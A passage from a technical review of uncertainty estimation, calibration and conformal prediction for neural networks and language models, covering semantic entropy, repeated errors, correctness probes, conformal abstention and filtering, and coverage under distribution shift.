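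The r-value helped more accurate models less. Across eight other similar models, it cut set size by 33.5% for the least accurate and 4.0% for the most accurate. Compared with averaging alone, the reductions were 9.9% and 0.4%. In another test, small adapters attached to an image classifier barely changed its predictions, and the sets were about as large as with the standard score. Zeng and colleagues also offer a theorem on set size, but half of it assumes that false labels enter the sets less often and concludes that the sets are smaller, so the support for the r-value comes mainly from the experiments.

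### NeuroForge

A σ that contains almost no information can still give perfect coverage. *NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) found this with networks that predict the velocity and pressure of the air around a wing section, for each cell of a grid. Such a network takes a few seconds, while the physical simulation it replaces takes about 25 minutes on 16 processor cores.

They calibrated intervals for the pressure on 100 simulated cases, using the score |y − ŷ|/σ and a 90% coverage target, and tested them on another 100. Coverage was 90.2% when σ came from Monte Carlo dropout and 91.5% when it was the spread of five separately trained networks.

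The multiplier q was 2.35 for the ensemble but about 1.6 billion for dropout. Randomly switching off 5% of the network's units hardly changed its predictions, so σ was close to zero everywhere. The score divides the error by σ and the interval multiplies by σ again, so a σ that is nearly the same in every cell cancels out. As a result, the dropout intervals had almost the same width everywhere, while the ensemble's were wider where its members disagreed. Both met the coverage target, but only the ensemble's intervals could help an engineer identify doubtful parts of the prediction.

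Jabbary and Ghanavati also tested every smaller ensemble they could form from the five networks. The calibration error in the table compares stated and measured coverage over a range of levels, so it can be large even when coverage at the 90% target is correct.

| Source of σ | Multiplier q | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | about 1.6 billion | 0.31 |
| 2 networks | 9.98 | 0.199 |
| 3 networks | 3.74 | 0.113 |
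| 4 networks | 2.75 | 0.087 |
| 5 networks | 2.35 | 0.074 |

Coverage was between 90.5% and 91.5% for every ensemble size. Two networks sometimes predict similar wrong values by chance, which makes σ far too small, and q has to be large to compensate. Adding networks makes this rarer, and four networks did nearly as well as five.

Dropout's failure was specific to this network. On a weaker one with a different design, dropout gave multipliers between 0.77 and 1.75, so σ was already close to the right scale. The ensemble result also comes from a single training run, although 20 new divisions of the cases into calibration and test sets gave an average coverage of 89.9% with little variation. The calibration pools the grid cells of each case, and the errors of neighbouring cells are related. A hundred cases therefore contain much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated cells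 would, and the rank argument does not strictly hold cell by cell.

Another experiment, with a weaker network, showed why the engineer has to calibrate the output that users receive. Jabbary and Ghanavati had trained a second network to correct the first one's predictions, but it made some of the weaker network's predictions worse. Intervals calibrated on the uncorrected pressure predictions covered 86.4% of the true values before the correction and 77.7% after it. Recalibrating on the corrected predictions raised coverage to 83.4%. These figures are rough because they come from 15 calibration cases and 15 test cases, but a separate test with 20 of each showed the same pattern.

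The ensemble's spread also helped rank whole predictions, identifying the worst tenth of the 200 test cases with an AUROC of 0.894. A check of how far each predicted flow violated the equations of fluid motion reached 0.871, and the two together reached 0.905. Rejecting the 10% of cases with the worst combined score achieved about 91% of the reduction in average error that perfect knowledge of the errors would have allowed, compared with 67% for the physics check alone. The physics check took about a millisecond per case, and running the five networks took ten seconds.

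## How can a monitor judge a language model's answers?

The methods described so far are mostly for models that choose among fixed labels or predict a number. A language model writes free text, so a monitor has to decide which answers mean the same thing before it can measure how much they vary. It often has to do this without access to the model's weights.

### Why free text is harder than a list of labels

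Suppose a language model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It's Canberra" 30%, "The capital is Canberra" 20% and "Sydney" 10%. The most probable wording has a probability of 0.4, but the three wordings that mean Canberra have a combined probability of 0.9. A monitor that reported the probability of the most probable wording would badly understate the model's confidence in Canberra.

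The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls as the text gets longer. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.95, their joint probability is 0.36. Developers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean over the tokens, but this can hide a low probability on the token that matters. If a sentence has 19 tokens at 0.99 and a date at 0.30, the mean is still 0.93.

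Even a perfect correction for wording and length would give the probability that the model writes an answer, which isn't the probability that the answer is true. A model that imitates its training data well will give a high probability to a misconception that is common in that data.

Many monitors can't read token probabilities because providers of commercial models often restrict access to them (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *ConfidenceBench*). *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts dozens of uncertainty methods by the access they need. Every Bayesian and ensemble method in the survey, including the Bayesian adapters described earlier, requires access to the model's internals. Most methods that compare several sampled answers need only the text of those answers.

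### Asking the model for its confidence

The simplest way to monitor a closed model is to ask it how confident it is in an answer, as a percentage. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option questions, which they kept private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions covered physical reasoning, calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could only guess, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times.

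Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores of the models, at 0.103 each. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, but would have scored 0.25 by stating 50% every time.

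Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so stating 82.7% confidence on every question would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was clearly better, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. However, these models are no longer the newest, and choosing among four options is very different from open-ended work.

Calibration was much worse on a much harder task. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). They had the model list 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them all for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures, eight because they already had solutions and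 five because their statements were faulty.

The model settled nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3%, although its average stated probability was 61.7%. The program Lean checked the proofs, some of which assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 17.6% |
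| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0% |

The ratings were far too high (ECE 0.513) but still useful for ranking (AUROC 0.714). Four of the 17 conjectures rated 0.75 or higher were solved, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could use such ratings to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to estimate the chance of success.

The experiment probably exaggerated the model's overconfidence because it included only problems the model rated above 50%, and such a selection tends to include the ones it overrates most. With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.1, and several of the nine had closely related solutions.

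### Semantic entropy

A monitor can also ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. This measure is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues applied to the detection of false answers in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A common method uses a separate language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other, and puts them in the same group only if both do.
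3. Calculate each group's share of the answers and compute the entropy of those shares.

If ten answers about Australia's capital come in the proportions given earlier, the entropy over the four wordings is 1.85 bits, mostly from harmless differences in wording. Grouping the answers by meaning leaves nine for Canberra and one for Sydney, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. An even split between the two cities would give an entropy of 1 bit. Some versions weight the answers by their token probabilities, but counting them, as here, requires only the text of the answers.

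The grouping can separate compatible answers. "In 1912" implies "in the early twentieth century", but the reverse isn't true, so the two answers end up in different groups and raise the entropy. The method also multiplies the computation for each question by the number of samples, and comparing the samples adds more. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that high entropy indicates uncertainty but doesn't identify its cause, such as a gap in the model's knowledge.

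### Errors that a model repeats

If the model answers "Sydney" all ten times, there is only one group and semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten right answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this kind of repeated wrong answer a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

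They then measured how well different monitors separated right answers from repeated errors and, separately, from errors that varied. The table shows AUROC for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions. A probe here is a small trained network that predicts errors from the model's hidden activations, also called hidden states.

| Monitor | Repeated errors | Varied errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
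| P(true) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Science probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Among the monitors that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting varied errors and the worst at detecting repeated ones. A repeated error has an entropy of 0, and no right answer can have less, so the AUROC for detecting repeated errors can hardly exceed 0.5. This AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and both sets of questions.

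Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer varied errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their total.

Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model can answer with or without a chain of reasoning with the same weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning from differences in size and training. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode, and Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match.

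Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. But reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. A monitor of a reasoning model has fewer errors to find, but comparing samples is probably a less effective way to find them.

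A second model can detect some repeated errors. On questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured strong agreement between models' errors, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the larger Llama model may have correctly answered many of the questions Qwen got wrong. Tan and colleagues made use of the difference between models' errors by feeding each answer to a second model, training a probe on that model's hidden states and combining the two probes' scores. This gave the best results in the table.

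### Heads that predict correctness

A probe of this kind is also called a correctness head. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues helped establish the approach in 2022 with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which models predicted, before answering a question, whether they would answer it correctly. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports that the 2022 work found that a separate head gave better estimates than training the model to write its confidence as text.

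Yax and colleagues investigated what such a head learns. For each multiple-choice question, they computed two quantities from the model's probabilities. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one.

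Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A head that follows consistency is therefore confident whether the favoured option is right or wrong.

Yax and colleagues used ten open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral's models and Microsoft's phi-4, all small enough to fit on one graphics processor when compressed. They used five dataset variants: academic questions with four or ten options, medical questions with four, and arithmetic problems with four or ten. They kept whole topics out of the training data for testing.

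Researchers trained a linear head on the model's final hidden state to predict whether its answer was correct, along with LoRA adapters that changed the hidden state to suit this task. The adapted models could no longer answer questions, so a developer would switch the adapters off while the model answers and on while the monitor judges the answer.

Before training, Yax and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence, and the stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy on the test topics. After training, the heads' predictions had a correlation of 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. Some of this gain may come from using a head instead of a stated number, because the comparison changed both that and the training.

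The heads were trained to predict accuracy, but their predictions sometimes correlated more strongly with consistency. On the medical questions, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B's head correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The head was highly confident about many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the true accuracy was often close to 0. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

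The difference seems to depend on how similar the test questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test problems lay between the training categories in difficulty, whereas a medical test topic such as ophthalmology was new. When Yax and colleagues gave academic and medical questions to heads trained on arithmetic, those heads also followed consistency more closely. Across 38,581 test questions, the heads' confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less like the training data.

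Yax and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state reflects how strongly it favours an answer, and that a falsehood learned from the training data can produce the same state as a fact. A head can instead learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. This works on questions similar to the head's training questions, but doesn't transfer to other subjects.

A head used far from its training data therefore shares much of semantic entropy's weakness, although it needs only one extra pass through the model instead of many samples. Tan and colleagues' probe trained on trivia is slightly more encouraging. It still had an AUROC of 0.73 on repeated science errors, so the hidden states contained some evidence that consistency doesn't capture. But all the wrong answers in its training data were repeated errors, an advantage an ordinary head would not have.

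These findings may not extend to frontier models or free text. Yax and colleagues tested only small open models on multiple-choice questions, without step-by-step reasoning. They also used only one embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare, to measure the distances between questions.

### How the methods compare

Ou and colleagues tested 21 uncertainty methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The models were given trivia questions, school mathematics and programming tasks, and answered both with and without reasoning first. The researchers compared the methods on seven measures of ranking, calibration and coverage. No method was best in every case, and the results depended on both the task and whether the model reasoned before answering.

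Two methods, Deg and EigV, performed best overall. Both sample several answers and score how similar each pair is in meaning. Deg averages these scores, while EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings without forcing each answer into one group. Both work without access to the model's internals, but they rely on differences between samples, so they are also likely to miss errors the model repeats.

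A signal that ranks answers well doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In Althoubi's study, eight open-weight models answered 1,171 problems eight times each. Althoubi compared majority voting, the simplest way to pick a final answer, with seven methods that weight votes by signals such as token probabilities, the length of the reasoning or the output of a probe.

None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. Five appeared to beat it before the correction, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. Weighted voting chose the same answer as majority voting 98.5% of the time and was right in 56.3% of the cases where they differed. Reasoning could also reverse a signal. In Qwen3 8B, a high token probability for the answer was a sign of correctness when the model answered without reasoning, but with reasoning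 it became a sign of error.

This is a strong result about choosing among sampled answers, but a monitor often has to decide whether to trust an answer the system has already chosen. A signal could help with that even if it never changes the outcome of a vote. For both tasks, a developer should use labelled answers from the model, in the mode users will get, to check whether higher values of the signal go with right or wrong answers.

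### What conformal methods guarantee for free text

An engineer can turn any of these scores into a rule with a conformal guarantee, but different rules control different errors.

Conformal abstention lets the model answer only if its uncertainty score is at or below a threshold. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, choose the threshold from the ranks of calibration scores, as in the split procedure. If 60% of calibration questions score at or below the threshold, the model will answer about 60% of new questions. This rule controls only how often the model withholds an answer. It requires no labels and would still control that rate if the scores were random noise.

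Xu and colleagues add a bound on how often the given answers are right. Suppose the model is right on half the calibration questions and 80% of those right answers pass the threshold. Right answers that pass then account for 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of all questions. The model answers 60% of questions, so about two-thirds of its answers should be right. Their formula is

P(right | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

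where 1 − β is the guaranteed share of right answers that pass, 1 − α is the target share of questions answered, and c is the number of right answers to the n calibration questions.

The derivation treats c/n as the model's true accuracy, but c/n is only an estimate. With 100 calibration questions and an accuracy of 50%, its standard error is 5 percentage points, and an error of that size moves the final figure by about 7 points. For small samples, the bound is therefore a reasonable estimate and not a strict guarantee, although it held in a test on factual questions with Google's Gemma 3 4B. Xu and colleagues also built an uncertainty score from the way hidden states change between layers. With this score, an average of 75% of the answers given were right across six datasets.

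They contrast their approach with a 2024 method by Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, which limits the probability that the model both answers and is wrong. That probability is measured over all questions, so a 5% limit permits a model that answers only 10% of them and gets half of those answers wrong.

Long answers are often partly right, and withholding them would lose the true parts, so conformal filtering removes only the doubtful claims. The engineer splits each calibration response into claims, gives each one a confidence score and has someone label it true or false. Suppose one response contains true claims scored 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 and a false claim scored 0.60. To remove the false claim, the filter must drop every claim scored 0.60 or lower, including the true one at 0.50.

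For each calibration response, the engineer records the highest score of any false claim, then takes the usual conformal threshold from the list. With 19 responses and a 10% error target, the threshold is the 18th smallest score on the list. The filter then keeps only the claims in a new response that score above the threshold. By the rank argument, at least 90% of filtered responses will contain no false claims, on average.

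Li, Hu and colleagues object in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) that filtered answers may become too vague to be useful. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because an empty response contains no false claims.

Li and colleagues prefer prediction sets. The system samples several answers and returns those whose confidence passes a threshold. The returned set should contain at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability.

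| Method | Error it controls | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention with a participation guarantee | Withholding more answers than intended | Whether the given answers are right |
| Abstention with a limit on joint risk | Answering wrongly, as a share of all questions | The share of given answers that are wrong |
| Claim filtering | Leaving at least one false claim in a response | How many true claims it removes |
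| Set of sampled answers | Leaving out every acceptable answer | How many wrong answers the set contains |

As with fixed labels, all four guarantees hold on average and assume exchangeability. A better score makes the output more useful but doesn't change the guarantees. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) computes the score with a small head on the model's hidden states and averages it over several rewordings of the question. On multiple-choice questions, the resulting prediction sets were up to two to four times smaller than those from the model's raw probabilities, mostly because of the head.

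### When no sampled answer is right

When a conformal method chooses among ten fixed labels, it can always reach its target coverage by returning more of them, because the right label is on the list. With free text, it can return only answers that the model sampled, so if all 20 sampled answers to a question are wrong, no threshold can produce a set that contains a right one.

Some earlier methods assumed that the samples for every question would include at least one right answer. An engineer could make this true of the calibration data by discarding questions without one. But the guarantee would then cover only new questions whose samples include a right answer, and nobody can tell in advance which questions those are.

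Li and colleagues keep the failed questions and use them to calculate the lowest error target that sampling can support. Suppose 12 of 99 calibration questions have no acceptable answer among their 20 samples. Even a set with all 20 samples would miss on those 12, so a guarantee of 95% coverage is out of reach. They define the floor as

α_l = f / (n + 1)

where f is the number of failed questions and n the number of calibration questions, which gives 12% in this example.

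This definition is slightly too optimistic. Li and colleagues' rule for choosing a threshold adds one possible error for the new question, so the target α must be at least (f + 1)/(n + 1), or 13% here. The difference matters only for small calibration sets. With the 2,000 calibration questions they used in most experiments, it is 0.05 percentage points.

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) reach the same floor in *Beyond Surface Statistics* by giving each failed question an infinite nonconformity score. If there are too many failed questions for the chosen coverage target, the threshold becomes infinite. The set then contains every sampled answer, but its coverage can still be below the target.

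Li and colleagues tested their method with five open models on six sets of questions, including medical and financial ones, and repeated the split between calibration and test questions 100 times. Coverage usually fell short when the target was below the floor, and met or stayed close to the target when it was above the floor. More samples lowered the floor, but each additional sample helped less. One likely reason is that a model may keep giving the same wrong answer, so sampling it again doesn't add a right one.

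The result also depends on what counts as an acceptable answer. In the main experiments, an answer passed if another model rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or higher. Two sentences that differ only in a date can score as very similar, so a set might count as containing a correct answer even if every answer in it has the wrong date. A stricter similarity threshold reduces this risk but raises the floor, because fewer samples pass.

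## Do the estimates stay calibrated when conditions change?

Usually they don't. Engineers fit temperature scaling, conformal thresholds and correctness heads to labelled examples collected before deployment, and the fit holds only while new cases resemble those examples. The type of change determines how a monitor fails and whether engineers can repair it without new labels.

### Four kinds of change

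Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and has calibrated a monitor for it on last year's patients.

The mix of inputs may change, as when the hospital admits more elderly patients, whose X-rays are harder to read, but any given X-ray indicates pneumonia as often as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It breaks the assumption that new inputs come in the same mix as the calibration inputs, so a property that held on average over the old mix can fail. In the earlier example, coverage was 99% on easy cases and 54% on hard ones. If hard cases rose from 20% to 50% of inputs, overall coverage would fall from 90% to 76.5%.

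The frequency of the labels may also change while the inputs that go with each label look the same, which statisticians call label shift. Suppose half the calibration patients had pneumonia, and the monitor correctly gave a certain kind of X-ray an 80% probability of pneumonia. That kind of X-ray is then four times as common among patients with pneumonia as among the others. If only 10% of this year's patients have pneumonia, the odds for such an X-ray fall from 4:1 to 4:9, and the right probability is about 31%. The monitor still gives 80% because it was calibrated at the old frequency.

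A change in the relation between inputs and labels is more serious. If a new lung disease produces the same shadows as pneumonia, the probability of each diagnosis for a given X-ray changes. The old labels then give wrong information about new patients, and the new X-rays may look no different from the old ones.

Finally, the deployed system may change while the patients and their diagnoses stay the same. For example, an engineer might compress the classifier so that it runs on a cheaper computer. This breaks the assumption that the same procedure scores both the calibration cases and the new ones.

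All four changes can break exchangeability, but they call for different repairs.

| Change | Assumption that fails | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Inputs come in the same mix as before | Give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, if there are any |
| New label frequencies | Each label is as common as before | Reweight the calibration examples by label, if the new frequencies are known |
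| New relation between inputs and labels | The same input has the same probability of each label | Collect new labels |
| Changed system | The same procedure produces all the scores | Run the old calibration examples through the new system |

Real changes often combine several of these. A new scanner may alter both the pictures and what a given pattern of pixels means.

### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared uncertainty methods for classifiers on data that moved further and further from the training data. They tested:

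- the ordinary softmax probability;
- temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on unshifted data;
- Monte Carlo dropout;
- ensembles of ten networks;
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which fits a distribution to weights throughout the network;
- versions of dropout and SVI that apply only to the last layer.

Ovadia et al. (2019) rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits, and distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. In a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of each advertisement's categories with random ones. They also gave networks inputs that had no right answer, such as photographs of house numbers for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

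Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift increased. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't carry over to shifted data. The methods had similarly low calibration errors on slightly distorted pictures, but temperature scaling's error rose steeply on heavily distorted ones. It still did better on those than the uncorrected softmax. On the advertisements, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

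Ensembles did best on most measures, and their lead tended to grow as the shift increased. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one. However, SVI was the most robust method on handwritten digits, though Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to train on larger datasets. Dropout also had a better Brier score than the ensemble on the advertisements once more than 60% of the categories were random.

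Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks to check whether ensembles did better only because they had more weights. The extra filters didn't improve results under medium or heavy shift. Abe and colleagues later found single wide networks that matched ensembles, so the check doesn't settle the question.

Both last-layer methods did worse than the ordinary softmax on distorted pictures and on house numbers. Feature collapse could explain this, but these methods were simple, and newer Bayesian heads may do better.

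### Does the old ranking hold?

Later work on image classifiers supports much of it. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that ensembles of three classifiers were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, regardless of the method then used to correct the probabilities. This was true both of classifiers trained from scratch and of those fine-tuned from large pretrained models, although the two groups' calibration errors differed greatly in size.

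Bayesian methods can have an advantage on unfamiliar data, but they may do worse on familiar data. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones were consistently better on familiar data, though the Bayesian ones did better on measures of performance on unfamiliar data.

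*Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off for a Bayesian head. It tested 16 frozen image networks on satellite pictures, with and without artificial cloud. Temperature scaling improved calibration on clear pictures but not on cloudy ones. At one level of cloud, it raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on pictures of the Earth, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose networks. Deep ensembles reduced the error only partly. A Gaussian-process head, which produces a distribution over functions of the frozen features, was the least overconfident under cloud at similar accuracy, but was less well calibrated on clear pictures. These results favour last-layer methods more than the 2019 results did.

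For fine-tuned language models the evidence against temperature scaling is weaker, since Samplawski and colleagues found it competitive with Bayesian adapters on changed inputs.

### Prediction intervals outside the training range

None of these comparisons includes conformal prediction. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested it alongside Bayesian networks and ensembles on seven engineering datasets. Each of the 12 methods produced intervals intended to contain the true value 95% of the time, and the study measured their actual coverage at three degrees of shift.

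With no shift, the test cases were a random sample from the same source as the training data. Under soft shift, they were concentrated at one end of a physical variable, such as temperature, but still overlapped the training data. Under hard shift, five of the seven datasets required extrapolation. For example, models trained on concrete samples up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older ones. In the other two datasets, the relation between inputs and outputs changed. Jet engines developed a new kind of fault, and an air-quality sensor calibrated before December stayed in use through the winter.

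The table gives average coverage for some of the methods. The worst group is the group of cases with the lowest coverage in each dataset, and the width is a share of the full range of true values.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
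| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal with a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |

The Bayesian network here has a distribution over all its weights, so the result doesn't directly concern a Bayesian head.

The deep ensemble no longer stands out on a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses. Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference between the methods' ranks on this score at any degree of shift. Seven datasets are too few to show that the methods are equally good, but the results don't support a general rule that ensembles cope best. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Across the 11 methods that always return an interval, coverage under hard shift averaged 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two.

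Conformal calibration could do little about extrapolation because it uses cases inside the old range to set how much to widen intervals. In a dataset on buildings, the models trained on designs with up to 25% glazing and then predicted the heating load at 40%. More glazing raises the heating load, but a model built from decision trees gives the same output for every glazing level beyond its last split. One conformal method based on such trees therefore predicted an average load of 22.8 kWh per square metre at 40% glazing, the value it had learned for 25%. The observed average was 25.4, and only 4% of the observed loads fell within the method's intervals.

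Intervals can cover the true values under shift and still be too wide to be useful. In a Gaussian process, uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, and a formula the engineer chooses determines how fast. On a dataset about ship engines, one version of the model covered every true value under hard shift, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of true values. Choosing the formula by its performance on the old data didn't reliably help. Across the methods that Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvements on held-out old data predicted improvements without shift and under soft shift, but had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under hard shift.

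The ensemble lost its calibration because its intervals were too narrow. The intervals still tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets. A few labels from the new conditions might be enough to rescale them, though Lawal and colleagues didn't test this. Split conformal prediction's constant-width intervals are less useful here because they don't show which predictions are likely to be worse.

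### Reweighting the calibration examples

Weighted conformal prediction is the standard repair for new inputs. It gives each calibration example the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_new and p_old are the densities of input x in the new and old data. An example that would be three times as common in the new data counts three times as much towards the threshold. In practice the engineer has to estimate the weights, typically with a classifier that learns to tell old inputs from new ones. This needs new inputs but not their labels.

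The new case also has a weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. With a 95% target, if the new case has more than 5% of the total weight, the calibration scores have less than the required 95%, so the interval is infinite and the method in effect abstains.

Uneven weights make this more likely because they leave fewer examples to set the threshold. The effective sample size measures the loss:

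effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

A hundred examples with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only about 4.

In Lawal and colleagues' test, weighted conformal prediction covered an average of 95% of the cases it answered under soft shift, and 91% in the worst group. It answered nearly every case on datasets with an effective size above 120, but abstained on 54% of the building cases, where the effective size was 12. Better weights wouldn't have prevented these abstentions, since using the exact weights on the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues knew them raised the abstention rate from 26% to 28%.

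Under hard shift, the method abstained on 98% of the extrapolation cases. Abstaining is right when no calibration example resembles the input, but the method still answered about 3% of the concrete cases, and its intervals contained the true value in only 67% of those.

Reweighting inputs cannot correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, and such a change can go unnoticed. The season and the air-quality sensor's ageing changed how its readings corresponded to carbon monoxide, yet at most 1.6% of the winter cases lay outside the training range on any one input. In one run, monthly coverage from December to March was 69–74% for the Gaussian process and 77–84% for the deep ensemble. Both had covered at least 93% of held-out hours from before December, so that check gave no warning.

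The way an engineer splits the data can also break exchangeability, even if nothing changes in deployment. The jet-engine data contain many measurements from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues put measurements from the same engine into both the training and calibration sets, the model's errors on the calibration set were too small, because it had already trained on those engines. On new engines of the same kind, split conformal coverage fell from 96% to 90%. In the worst of five groups, defined by remaining engine life, it fell from 90% to 78%. Putting all of an engine's measurements in the same set avoids this.

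### The same model and questions, different settings

A language model's scores can change even when users ask the same questions and nobody retrains it. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tests what happens when an engineer calibrates prediction sets under some settings and then runs the model under others.

They used eight small open models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The four benchmarks all have fixed labels:

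- CommonsenseQA, with everyday reasoning questions;
- DBpedia-14, which requires sorting texts into 14 categories;
- MMLU-Pro, with difficult academic questions and up to ten options;
- MobileActions, with commands for a phone.

The audit varied numerical precision and temperature. Precision is the number of bits that store each weight, and operators often lower it to save memory. The audit used 16-bit and 8-bit versions and a 4-bit format called NF4. Temperature divides the token logits, as in temperature scaling, but here it was a setting of the running model rather than a fitted correction. The audit ran each precision at temperatures of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, for 12 combinations.

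Doula and Mühlhäuser set a 90% coverage target. In their main experiment, the deployed models always ran at 4-bit precision with a temperature of 0.5. Matched calibration used the same settings, while mismatched calibration used each of the other 11 combinations in turn. The table gives coverage averaged over the eight models, and its worst case uses the most harmful calibration setting for each model.

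| Benchmark | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

### Why coverage failed, and why it sometimes rose

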